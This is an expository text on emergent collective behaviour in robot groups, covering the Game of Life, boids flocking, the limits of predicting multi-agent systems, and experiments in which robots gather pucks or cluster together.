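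Conway expected his Game of Life to produce surprises, but he wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern in it could grow without limit. He offered $50 for a proof or a counterexample by the end of 1970. Bill Gosper of MIT disproved the conjecture with a "glider gun", a pattern that indefinitely emits small moving patterns called gliders, so the number of live cells keeps rising.

In Conway's Game of Life, a small change to the starting pattern can greatly change how long it takes to settle. Seven counters in the shape of an H vanish by the sixth tick, but if the middle one starts one cell higher, the pattern takes 173 ticks to settle. Conway followed another pattern, of five counters, for 460 ticks without finding out how it would end. Players later ran it on computers and found that it settles after 1,103 ticks.

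### Three urges and a flock

The animator Craig Reynolds set out to produce a particular group behaviour, the flocking of birds, for computer animation. Plotting each bird's path by hand was tedious and likely to end in collisions, so he programmed a single simulated bird, which he called a *boid*, made copies, and let them respond to their neighbours. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes three rules that each boid follows, now usually called separation (avoiding collisions with nearby boids), alignment (matching their speed and direction) and cohesion (staying close to them).

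In a simple version, the program updates each boid's velocity *v* at every step as follows:

new *v* = *v* + *w*₁*S* + *w*₂*A* + *w*₃*C*

*S* is the sum of pushes away from each neighbour, each inversely proportional to the square of the distance to that neighbour. *A* is the neighbours' average velocity minus the boid's own. *C* points from the boid to the average position of its neighbours. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set the strength of each term, and the program limits the boid's speed before moving it.

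Two boids are flying in the same direction at speeds of 4 and 2, with only alignment acting on them. If *w*₂ is 0.25, the faster boid slows to 4 + 0.25 × (2 − 4) = 3.5 and the slower one speeds up to 2.5. The gap halves at every step. If *w*₂ is 1, they overcorrect, swapping speeds at every step, and their speeds never match. If *w*₂ is 0, their speeds don't change.

With the alignment weight set to zero, a flock stays together but has no common direction, like a cloud of gnats. Near-misses also become more likely, because matching velocities helps boids keep a steady distance from one another. With the cohesion weight at zero, the boids may still line up, but any small difference in heading carries them apart, and nothing brings them back once they are out of range. Without separation, cohesion pulls the boids together until they overlap. Jond (2025) points out in *A Minimal Model for Emergent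 Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* that two well-known flocking models, Vicsek and Cucker-Smale, lack collision avoidance.

Reynolds found that the weights were hard to adjust and that adding up urges could make a boid crash. If a boid approaching a wall has one urge to turn left and an equal urge to turn right, they cancel, and it flies straight into the wall. Above a grid of streets between skyscrapers, north and east may both be good directions, but averaging them sends the boid northeast into a building. He therefore ranked the urges. Each boid has a fixed amount of acceleration per step, which goes to avoiding crashes before anything else.

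He also found that a boid must not have too much information about the flock. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a widely scattered flock collapsed towards a single point. When each boid responded only to its neighbours, a flock could split to pass an obstacle, because a boid with close neighbours is unaffected when the rest turn away.

The boids' unexpected behaviour delighted Reynolds until he had deadlines to meet, when he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". His experience shows a limit to Braitenberg's law. It may be easy to invent a machine that does something interesting, but it is harder to make it do a particular thing at a particular moment. Reynolds eventually gave his boids a fourth urge, to fly towards a target that the animator could move, so his scripted flocks combine emergent behaviour with some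 central control.

Engineers have since built flocks of drones, wheeled robots and robot fish. Jin and colleagues' wheeled robots keep apart by moving towards the emptier side. Jond's 2025 model keeps the three flocking rules but sets the distance at which attraction and repulsion balance to a constant multiplied by the number of neighbours. If the constant is half a metre, a robot with four neighbours settles about 2 metres from them, and one with eight settles about 4 metres away. A second constant sets how much the robots' velocities differ. As it grows, the group changes gradually from an orderly flock into a disorderly swarm. Robots low on energy reduce both constants, so they bunch together and fly at more similar velocities to save power.

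Jond's own tests are simulations. On real drones, the same update has to work with sensor readings that are late and slightly wrong, and the drones would collide where simulated boids would overlap on a screen.

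## Why reading the code is not enough: the limits of prediction

A program determines what one robot does in each situation. In a group, the other robots help create those situations, so an engineer who has read every line of code still has to work out which situations will arise. Sometimes there are too many to check, and sometimes the question itself is so hard that a faster computer would not help.

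### Too many combinations

Suppose a robot has 1,000 distinguishable states, each a combination of factors such as its position, battery level and current program step. An engineer checking one state a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Each state of one robot can occur with each state of another, so two robots have 1,000 × 1,000 joint states, and twenty have 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰. A computer checking a billion of these a second would need about 3 × 10⁴³ years. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number of robots in each state matters, and the number of joint states drops to about 5 × 10⁴¹, which is still far too many to check.

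Many joint states can't occur, for example because two robots can't stand in the same place. But the engineer has to find out which ones the group can reach, and that search may itself be enormous. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gave an early procedure for model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states for a violation of a stated property. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map of joint states. Adding one robot can make that map 1,000 times larger, and so can make the search take 1,000 times as long. According to Clarke, Grumberg and Long's *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, the first such programs could handle a few thousand states, enough for one of these robots but not for two. Within about ten years the limit was much higher.

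Watching a group of robots can fail to reveal what they will do, even when each robot is very simple. Imagine sixty robots in a row, each with one arm lowered. The first robot, at the left end, switches its arm between up and down every second. Each of the others switches its arm whenever the robot on its left lowers its own. The second arm first goes up after 2 seconds, the third after 4, the fourth after 8, and the sixtieth after 2⁵⁹ seconds, which is about 18 billion years.

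This row is easy to predict on paper because it is counting in binary. With a few more states per robot, a row can serve as a computer's memory and run any program that fits. Whether the last arm ever goes up then depends on what the program computes. Computer scientists call such questions *PSPACE-complete*, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody has found a method that answers all of them quickly, and most experts doubt that one exists. But this difficulty concerns the worst case. Engineers don't design delivery robots to run arbitrary programs this way, and rules written for an ordinary purpose often have regularities that a search can exploit.

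### Questions that no general procedure can answer

Given enough time, an engineer could settle any question about which states those twenty robots can reach, because the robots have a finite number of joint states. Conway's Game of Life has infinitely many possible states because its board is infinite.

Players can also build a computer in the Game of Life by connecting logic gates, and Conway proved that such a computer can carry out any algorithm. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) notes in *Weak Emergence* that glider guns, together with patterns that destroy any glider that hits them, can act as these gates. A glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. A NOT gate turns each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. In one standard design, a glider gun fires a steady stream of gliders across the path of the incoming signal. When an incoming glider hits one from the stream, both vanish and leave a gap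 in the stream. Where the signal has a gap, the stream's glider passes through.

A limit that Alan Turing found in 1936 therefore applies to the Game of Life. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. One could then write a program, Contrary, that reads a program's text, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker answers "stops" and stops if the checker answers "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

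If a computer built in the Game of Life destroyed itself and left an empty board when its program stopped, a procedure that could decide for every pattern whether it dies out could also decide for every program whether it stops, which is impossible. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) draws the same parallel. If a pattern does die out, running it will eventually show this, but if it doesn't, the player may never know whether to keep waiting.

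On a board with edges, the problem disappears in principle. A 10 by 10 board has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, so every run eventually dies out or returns to an earlier pattern and repeats.

Undecidability matters for real robots when a designer leaves the number of machines open, even though each robot has finite memory and every fleet is finite. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such design, whether a stated property holds at every size. For example, a fleet could run a computer program, with each robot storing one square of its memory, and sound an alarm if the program stops. An engineer can check a fleet of any given size, but to be sure that no fleet ever sounds the alarm, she would have to know that the program never stops, however much memory it gets. If the program needs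 101 squares to finish, no test with up to 100 robots would set off the alarm. Asimov's Dave coped with five subsidiaries and failed with six. No general method can calculate from a design the size beyond which it is safe to stop testing.

Both results still allow prediction in particular cases, because "undecidable" means only that no single procedure gives the right answer every time. Anybody with a computer can find out, for example, what happens to the five-counter pattern that Conway followed without reaching the end. Lehmann and Rabin proved that their randomised program avoids deadlock at a table of any size. A designer can also choose a type of system for which a general procedure exists. If all the machines are identical, have no leader and communicate only in simple exchanges between pairs, an algorithm can check certain properties, including freedom from deadlock, for every number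 of machines at once.

### No way to skip ahead

Even when a question about a system is certain to be answered eventually, finding the answer can take as long as running the system. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such systems *computationally irreducible*. Finding their state after a million steps takes a million steps, or a calculation of about the same length. A lone glider on an empty board is easier to predict. After watching it move one cell diagonally in four ticks, anyone can work out that it will move a million cells in four million ticks. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Conway's five-counter pattern.

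Bedau based a definition of emergence on this difference. A fact about a whole system, such as "the number of live cells grows forever", is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the starting conditions and the rule for how the parts change, but can be derived only by simulation, applying the rule step after step. This is much narrower than the definition of emergent behaviour used so far. The standstill at the doorway is emergent under that earlier definition, but it isn't weakly emergent, because deriving it takes only a line of reasoning. The glider's motion probably isn't weakly emergent either.

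Bedau insisted that his definition does not depend on what people happen to know, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate the system. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson has objected that a definition based on what one can derive describes our knowledge of the system, not the system itself. The more awkward problem for an engineer is that irreducibility is hard to establish. Bedau wrote only that, as far as anyone knew, there was no alternative to letting the five-counter pattern run. Wolfram based his belief that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible on numerical experiments, and Israeli and Goldenfeld note that it is not always clear how to compare the running times of different kinds of calculation.

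A simulation also shows only what happens from one starting position, while the engineer usually wants to know about all of them. With real robots, unlike in the Game of Life, nobody knows the starting position exactly. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately then extends good prediction by only about ten seconds. Bedau counts this sensitivity to starting conditions, which the weather also shows, as one of several sources of weak emergence.

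### Coarser questions have easier answers

Most people want to know whether a doorway will clear or a fleet will spread out, rather than where every robot will be. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for systems in which questions like these can be answered without simulating every step, even though predicting the details may require a full simulation.

They worked with the simplest *cellular automata*, systems in which all cells change at the same time according to a fixed local rule. The Game of Life runs on a two-dimensional grid, while their automata have a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

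Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and uses a table, *P*, to turn each block into one coarse cell. It then looks for a rule *g* for the coarse cells that satisfies

*P*(*f*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

for every choice of three neighbouring blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Here *f*ᴺ means running the original rule for *N* ticks and reading off the middle block. In other words, running the full system for *N* ticks and then blurring the picture must give exactly the same result as blurring first and running the coarse system for one tick. If the two disagree for even one starting pattern, the search moves on to another table or block size.

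Rule 146 shows what this can achieve. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. Most starting patterns produce results that look random. The example here starts with nine black cells, shown as #. The coarse version on the right replaces each block of three cells with a single cell, which is black only if all three are black.

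```
tick 0   . . . # # # # # # # # # . . .     . # # # .
tick 1   . . # . # # # # # # # . # . .
tick 2   . # . . . # # # # # . . . # .
tick 3   # . # . # . # # # . # . # . #     . . # . .
```

The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one tick earlier. They do so because three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one tick earlier, which a reader can check by trying the possibilities. Those five must come from seven, and so on, so a black patch three cells wide at tick 1,000 requires 2,003 black cells in a row at the start. A reader can find out whether there will be such a patch by checking the starting row, without running the automaton, although the flickering between the patches may well be irreducible.

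In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld reported coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes into which Wolfram had sorted them by apparent complexity. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right, black and white, or both pairs exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these rules lack a coarse description or only need larger blocks. Song and Grochow estimated in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) that trying every possible table for blocks of seven cells would take about 10²⁷ years, because the number of tables grows so fast with block size. Their search abandons a table as soon as one entry leads to a contradiction, which let them cover blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop.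 They found 56 new links between rules, but none for the 16 exceptions, whose status they left open.

Prediction is harder than the count of 240 suggests, because some of the coarse descriptions contain very little information. Rule 110 can run any computation, so parts of its behaviour are undecidable, but it has a coarse description in which everything turns white after one step. This works because the sequence white, black, white, black, white can never arise under rule 110 if it was not there at the start. The table represents that sequence as black and everything else as white, so the coarse picture correctly shows that the sequence will not come back. The physicists called this example trivial. Rule 146 is a better example, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

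Rule 184 is closer to robots. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right at each tick if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse version has three colours, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. We can work out some facts about this road without simulating it. If 60 cars share a circular road of 100 cells, 40 cells are empty. Each moving car needs an empty cell in front of it, so at any tick at most 40 cars can move and at least 20 must wait, wherever the cars started.

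A coarse description does not always follow from the rules so neatly. The most obvious one for the Game of Life tracks only *p*, the fraction of cells that are live, and treats the cells as independent of one another. A cell will be live at the next tick if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is live and has exactly two. The new fraction is therefore

56*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵ + 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁶

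because there are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to choose two. Starting from a half-filled board and repeating the calculation, one arrives at about 37% live cells. In actual runs the board thins out to about 3%. The formula fails because live cells are not independent. They end up in small stable clumps with empty space between them.

*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) tested two kinds of model on the Game of Life. Simple equations for the whole board predicted well once fitted to simulation data, but a model built up from the cell rules failed badly. An engineer may therefore be able to predict a group's behaviour without being able to derive the prediction from the code. She first has to watch the group, or a good simulation of it, and she has little reason to trust the fitted equations under very different conditions.

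### Whether surprise should count

Behaviour that one engineer can predict may surprise another, and some researchers have made surprise part of the definition of emergence. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) proposed a test with three conditions, modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language, such as "steer away from close neighbours". Second, an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language, such as "the flock parts around an obstacle". Third, the link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

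Simulated wasps that build lifelike nests passed the test. So did a single simulated ant that turns right or left depending on the colour of the cell it lands on and repaints the cell. After thousands of moves, it starts to build an endless straight "highway". A wall-following robot failed, because anyone who knew that one part of its program sought walls and another avoided obstacles could work out the result. Reynolds's boids passed in 1987, but the three researchers thought the boids might fail by 1999, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that it no longer surprised anybody.

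The boids' program had not changed, so the verdict depends on the audience. That makes surprise a poor way to classify machines, but a company can still treat it as a warning about its own products. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, contrast a mail cart that follows a painted line with a cleaning robot whose program comes from simulated evolution. The cart's engineer can predict its path with ordinary geometry. The cleaning robot's engineer can report that it picks up 72% of the rubbish (an invented figure) but cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper therefore recommend that a company review its testing much more strictly before selling a product like the cleaning robot. However, surprise is informative only if people state their expectations beforehand, and the 1999 paper suggests a version of the test in which the observer records hers before the run.

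Vega and Nowzari argue that emergence depends on what the observer knows. Their example is six evenly spaced dots moving round a circle. The dots could be painted on a turning disc, or they could be separate objects carried round by the same current. They could also be robots with one crude sensor each, which turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't, or robots with a controller designed to keep them evenly spaced around a target. All four would look the same on film, so two observers with different knowledge may classify the motion differently.

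The observers disagree, but the four mechanisms differ no matter who is watching, and an experiment could distinguish most of them. If somebody held one of the six dots still, all six would stop if they were on the disc. If they were in the current, the other five would keep drifting unless they bumped into it. Both kinds of robot would probably react. Moving the target could then help tell the robots apart, since it should affect only those with the controller. Walter wrote of his two-cell brains that watching is sometimes not enough and one has to interfere.

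### Does the word explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, objects to using "emergence" as an explanation. He points out that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore adds almost no information. The crash is as mysterious as before, but the speaker feels that he has explained it. Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows.

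This criticism is right about explanations. Calling a standstill at a doorway emergent doesn't help anyone to end it, whereas knowing that each robot is waiting for the other to go suggests making them wait for different lengths of time. Similarly, Lanning gives the robots' crowding a name, "ghosts in the machine", without saying what would make it stop.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling something emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. Whether it does depends on the definition. The one used here excludes VIKI's revolt, which a central computer ordered, and a crowd of robots that head for the same crack of light without affecting one another. Calling a pattern emergent is therefore a claim that could be false, and an engineer can test it by preventing the machines from influencing one another. If the pattern survives, it wasn't emergent. If it disappears,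 the engineer knows that the cause lies in the interactions but still has to find it.

### Something more than the parts

All the obstacles so far can arise even if the parts and their surroundings determine what the group does. *Strong emergence* is the claim that sometimes they don't. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished it from weak emergence in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). In a chapter published in 2006, he called a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. His definition of weak emergence requires only that truths about the phenomenon be unexpected, which is looser than Bedau's.

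Chalmers argues that if anything is strongly emergent with respect to physics, then the known kind of physical law is incomplete and there must be additional fundamental laws. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, likewise distinguishes weak emergence, which fits the view that everything is physical, from strong emergence, which does not. Bedau considered a version in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He granted that this was logically possible but called it "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few papers by two scientists, most about 25 years old, which suggested to him that no working research programme relied on it.

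Schmickl's title applies the term to the Game of Life because his models, built from the cell rules, could not predict what the board would do. This is a different and weaker sense of the term. Applying the rules tick by tick gives the right number of live cells, so the number can be deduced from the rules, even though Schmickl's attempt to deduce it by a shorter route failed.

The same is true of every group of simulated robots. The simulation derives the group's behaviour step by step from the programs and the starting conditions, and strong emergence rules out such a derivation. Physical robots leave a little more room for doubt because they often behave differently from their simulations. But the cause is usually ordinary, such as a slipping wheel, packed snow or a lamp that the designer forgot the other machine could detect. Evidence for strong emergence would have to come from a group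 that still departed from its simulation after engineers had included every such influence, and no robot experiment described here comes close to providing it.

Lanning's suggestion that the robots might have a soul is the closest the film comes to claiming strong emergence. Even if the stored robots were conscious, Chalmers's argument would be about what it is like to be one of them, and would give no reason to doubt that their programs, bodies and surroundings could explain why they stood together.

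## Experiments in which robots gather or build heaps

Real robots do crowd together, sometimes when running programs only a few lines long. Researchers use the term *aggregation* for the gathering of scattered agents into one or a few clusters. They have produced it in several different ways, so Lanning's question of why robots in an empty space group together has more than one answer. In the earliest experiments, the robots gathered objects rather than one another.

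### Corpses and pucks

The idea for these experiments came from ants. If many corpses lie scattered outside a nest, workers pick them up, carry them about and drop them. Small clusters soon appear, then become fewer and larger until all the corpses lie in one or two heaps. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues reproduced this sequence in a computer simulation with positive feedback: an ant was more likely to drop a corpse where other corpses already lay.

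According to Holland and Melhuish's *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics* (1999), Deneubourg's simulated ants could also sort two types of object into separate groups, as real ants do with eggs and larvae. Each ant had to know what it was carrying and remember what it had recently come across, to estimate how common each type was nearby. The study was a simulation, although the title of Deneubourg's paper mentions "ant-like robots".

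Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, then made heaps with physical robots that had no memory at all. Each robot was a battery-powered platform, 21 by 17 centimetres, with a C-shaped gripper in front for pushing things along the floor. The arena was a square 2.5 metres on a side, and the researchers set out 81 pucks in it, each 4 centimetres across, on a regular grid. A robot had two infrared sensors for obstacles, which the pucks did not trigger, and a switch that closed when the gripper was pushing three pucks or more. It could not detect one or two pucks. It followed three rules:

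- If no sensor or switch is active, drive straight ahead.
- If there is an obstacle, turn away from it on the spot through a random angle, keeping any pucks in the gripper.
- If the gripper is pushing three or more pucks, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and then turn through a random angle.

The rule about obstacles took priority over the rule about dropping pucks.

At first, a robot scoops up single pucks and leaves them in threes. Within about ten minutes, there are clusters of up to ten pucks. A robot that hits one of these head-on meets too much resistance, backs off and leaves any pucks it was carrying. A robot that clips the edge may carry off one or two pucks, which it later adds to another cluster. Some clusters grow quickly and others disappear. Two or three large ones remain, and the robots move pucks back and forth between them for a long time until there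 is only one.

This last step initially surprised the researchers, because the robots can't tell a heap of four pucks from a heap of forty. The geometry of the collisions explains it. Suppose a round heap is 20 centimetres across, and a robot knocks pucks loose only if its path crosses the heap within 2 centimetres of either edge. (The 2 centimetres is an invented figure.) Paths across 4 centimetres of the heap's width then remove pucks, and paths across the other 16 centimetres hit the heap squarely. A heap with four times as many pucks is 40 centimetres across, so the corresponding widths are 4 and 36 centimetres. A robot that arrives with one puck adds it to the small heap in four hits out of five and to the large heap in nine out of ten. It is also twice as likely to hit the large heap.

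A robot carrying two pucks leaves them where it hits other pucks, and an empty robot can only take pucks away. In every case, a larger heap is more likely to gain pucks and less likely to lose them. Because the number of pucks is fixed, the large heaps grow as the small ones shrink. The robots influence one another by stigmergy, since each change to a heap alters the odds that the next robot will add or remove pucks. The robots never stop, so after the single heap has formed, they keep knocking pucks off it and bringing them back.

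One robot working alone also finished the job, so the heap is not group behaviour in the strict sense used here, although the robots' rules contain no reference to a heap. A lone robot responds to the results of its own earlier actions, and a robot in a group also responds to the results of the other robots' actions.

### When another robot makes things worse

Beckers and colleagues ran the experiment three times with each number of robots from one to five. The average time to a single heap fell from one robot to two and again to three, then rose with four and with five. Three robots needed about two hours. (In a variant described below, they took 126 minutes, slightly longer than their average.)

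To find out why more robots were slower, the researchers put the pucks in five equal clusters and counted how often robots met in 20 minutes. Four robots had just over 100 more meetings than three. A typical meeting occupies both robots for 4 seconds, so 100 meetings use more than 13 minutes of robot time. The fourth robot adds 20 minutes of robot time, so the net gain is less than 7 minutes.

That is still a gain, so lost time alone cannot explain why four robots were slower than three. Damage to the heaps probably explains the rest. When two robots meet beside a heap, they turn away from each other. Avoiding obstacles takes priority over dropping pucks, so they can sweep the heap apart as they turn. Each number of robots was tested in only three runs, so the exact best number is less certain than the general pattern.

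The team also tried to choose where the heap would form. They put a large saucer on the floor as an artificial first heap, and three robots gathered the pucks around it. They then put down both a saucer and a larger plate to see which one the heap would form around. After 300 minutes, the plate was sitting on top of most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually pushing the saucer towards it. Beckers and colleagues remarked that neither would have happened in a simulation. A programmer could have included pucks that slide under plates only by thinking of it beforehand.

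### Heaps from obstacle avoidance

In 1996, Maris and te Boekhorst obtained heaps from robots programmed only to avoid obstacles. Each robot had two infrared sensors, one aimed left of straight ahead and one aimed right, with a blind spot between them. Holland and Melhuish mention these robots, along with those of Beckers and colleagues, as minimal machines that could cluster objects.

A robot that detects an object on its left turns right, as its programmer intended. If the object is directly in front, neither sensor detects it, and the robot drives on, pushing the object along. When a second object comes within range of one of the side sensors, the robot turns away and leaves the first object next to the second. Two objects side by side take up more space than one, so they are more likely to trigger a sensor and have another object left beside them.

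This program contains nothing about pushing, carrying or collecting. The heaps depend as much on where the sensors are, how wide the objects are and whether they slide as on the program itself. Adding a third sensor in the middle should stop the heaps from forming, even with the same rule, "turn away from whatever you detect". The robots also had trouble getting objects back from the edge of the arena, and the researchers counted any object pushed against a wall as lost.

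Holland and Melhuish describe a similar effect that they call *passive stigmergy*, in which an earlier action changes the result of what an agent does, but not what it decides to do or how it does it. In their example, ruts left by earlier cars on a muddy track divert a driver from the course she is steering, and her own wheels deepen the ruts. Their robots, which had no memory or sense of direction, clustered and sorted two types of Frisbee using simpler rules than anyone had proposed for ants. They argue that the robots succeeded by exploiting real-world physics, and that researchers who relied on simulation alone might miss how much stigmergy can do.

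### Robots that gather themselves

Robots can also gather by pausing. In BEECLUST, a method its inventors based on the behaviour of young honeybees, a robot that meets another robot stops and waits before driving on. It waits longer in certain places, for example where the light is brighter, so robots collect there. They do not need to locate the bright place or compare it with other places.

Most other methods require robots to do more, such as estimating the size of a cluster before deciding whether to join it, or measuring the distance and direction of every neighbour. In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014), Gauci, Chen and colleagues removed nearly all of these requirements. Their robots have no memory and do no arithmetic. Each has a single sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead, at any distance, which provides one *bit* of information, a yes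 or a no.

Such a robot can do only two things, one for each reading. With two wheels, its whole program consists of four numbers: the speeds of the left and right wheels when it sees nothing, and their speeds when it sees a robot. The researchers let each number take 21 values from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards), which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 possible programs. They tried each one in 100 simulations with ten robots. The best was

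(−0.7, −1, 1, −1)

When the robot sees nothing, both wheels turn backwards, the right one faster, so the robot reverses clockwise round a circle. The radius of the circle is half the distance between the wheels, multiplied by the sum of the two speeds and divided by their difference. The study used a small laboratory robot, the e-puck, whose wheels are 5.1 centimetres apart, so the radius is 2.55 × 1.7/0.3 = 14.45 centimetres. When the robot sees another robot, its wheels turn in opposite directions at full speed, and it spins clockwise on the spot.

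Neither movement takes a robot towards the other one, so it is not obvious why this brings robots together. Driving straight at a robot that comes into view, which an engineer might well try first, did worse in the search.

Gauci and colleagues worked out what happens with one moving robot and one that stands still. The moving robot reverses round its circle until the other comes into view. It then spins until it loses sight of the other and starts a new circle. The spin has shifted the centre of the circle towards the stationary robot. If *d* is the distance from the old centre to the stationary robot, *R* the radius of the circle and *r* the radius of a robot, the new distance *d*′ satisfies

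*d*′² = *d*² − 4*Rr*

The e-puck has a radius of 3.7 centimetres, so *d*² falls by about 214 square centimetres on each lap. The robots count as gathered when *d* is at most *R* + 2*r*, or 21.85 centimetres. If the centre starts 50 centimetres away, *d*² has to fall from 2,500 to 477, which takes at most ten laps. At just over 8 seconds a lap, the robot arrives within about 84 seconds.

They also gave a proof for two moving robots, using numerical calculations where they could not solve the equations exactly. They had no proof for larger groups, but in simulations with up to 1,000 robots, every run ended in a single cluster.

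For the physical test, the researchers placed 40 e-pucks at random positions and orientations in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres and let them run for 15 minutes. In 27 of 30 trials, all 40 robots ended up in one cluster. In two trials, one robot was left out. In the remaining trial, the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted the robots.

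In a typical trial, the robots had formed two clusters after three minutes. The clusters touched after six minutes and had merged after nine. They moved although no robot was steering them. A robot on the rim that sees no other cluster backs away and often settles elsewhere on the rim, where another cluster may come into view. When many robots do this, the whole cluster moves slowly towards its neighbour. The equations for two robots do not predict this movement, because it happens only in a cluster.

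The same team's *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* (2014) extended the approach to gathering objects into heaps. Robots with similarly simple sensors could build heaps even if they could not tell objects from other robots, but they did significantly better if they could tell them apart.

### Four robots that never meet

Gauci's rule does not always work. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that four robots can get stuck in two separate pairs. The robots in each pair stand back to back, and none of the four has another robot in view. Each therefore tries to reverse, but its partner pushes back with equal force, so neither moves and no other robot comes into view. A similar arrangement exists for every larger number of robots, with one group of three if the number is odd.

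As at the doorway, the standstill requires perfect balance. Daymude and colleagues note that it does not occur in practice with e-pucks, because wheel slip and collisions push the robots slightly out of line until they slide past each other. They also simulated the rule on a grid, where nothing can slip, and the robots often jammed. Adding deliberate sensor errors freed them, and the groups gathered fastest when each sensor gave the wrong answer about 22% of the time. With very few errors the robots stayed jammed for long periods, and with many more they wandered almost at random.

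Too much noise also stops the rule from working in more realistic simulations, but the amount it can tolerate depends on how long the simulation runs. Daymude and colleagues stopped their runs after 300 seconds and found that the rule worked well with errors of up to 5%. Gauci and colleagues ran theirs for 1,800 seconds, and their robots still gathered when the chance of missing a robot and the chance of seeing one that wasn't there added up to nearly 60%.

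Even the proof for two robots had a gap. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, pointed out that two robots can reverse round the same circle, one behind the other, without seeing each other, because each looks along a straight line while the other follows the curve. They simulated 10,000 random starts, and 4.24% failed. When they changed the wheel speeds to make the circle smaller than a robot, so that two robots could not share one, every start succeeded, but they had no proof that this would always happen.

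They did prove that another rule brings two robots together. Each robot spins on the spot until it sees another robot, then drives straight at it. If neither sees the other, both spin until at least one does. If only one sees the other, it drives forward until they touch or the other sees it too. If both see each other, they drive until they touch. The same rule can fail to gather four robots. If they start in two pairs, with the robots in each pair touching face to face, they push against their partners forever.

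Steinberg and Solovey then proved that no rule of this kind works for every number of robots. For each of the sensor's two readings, a rule can make the robot drive straight forwards or backwards, curve forwards or backwards, spin, or stand still. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 types of rule, and for each type they found an arrangement from which the robots never gather. One arrangement is a ring of robots with another trapped inside. Under Gauci's rule, the robots in the ring face outwards, see nothing and try to reverse, but their neighbours block them. The robot in the middle always sees another robot, so it spins forever.

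The theorem assumes perfect sensors and wheels that do not slip, so the two researchers also simulated the ring with noise and slipping. Some runs still failed under every condition they tried, and generally more failed as the ring grew from 6 robots to 11. Part of the apparent conflict with the good results from physical robots comes from different definitions of a cluster. Steinberg and Solovey required the robots to be practically touching, whereas Gauci and colleagues counted two robots as belonging to the same cluster if no third robot would fit between them. By the looser definition, a closed ring of 11 touching robots with one in the middle is a single cluster, because the ring's radius is only about 3.5 times a robot's, which leaves no room for another robot between the middle one and the ring. The ring would need at least 13 robots to leave enough room.

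For an engineer who wants robots to gather on a laboratory floor, the 30 physical trials are a better guide than the theorem, and their results are encouraging. However, they do not guarantee that the robots will always gather. The theorem rules out such a guarantee for ideal robots, and nobody has proved one for real robots that slip.

### Crowding without any attraction

Gauci's robots respond to others at a distance. Robots can also gather without seeking one another or responding to anything beyond their immediate neighbours, as long as they slow down sharply in crowded areas. Physicists call this mechanism *motility-induced phase separation* and know it from studying swimming bacteria and other self-propelled particles.

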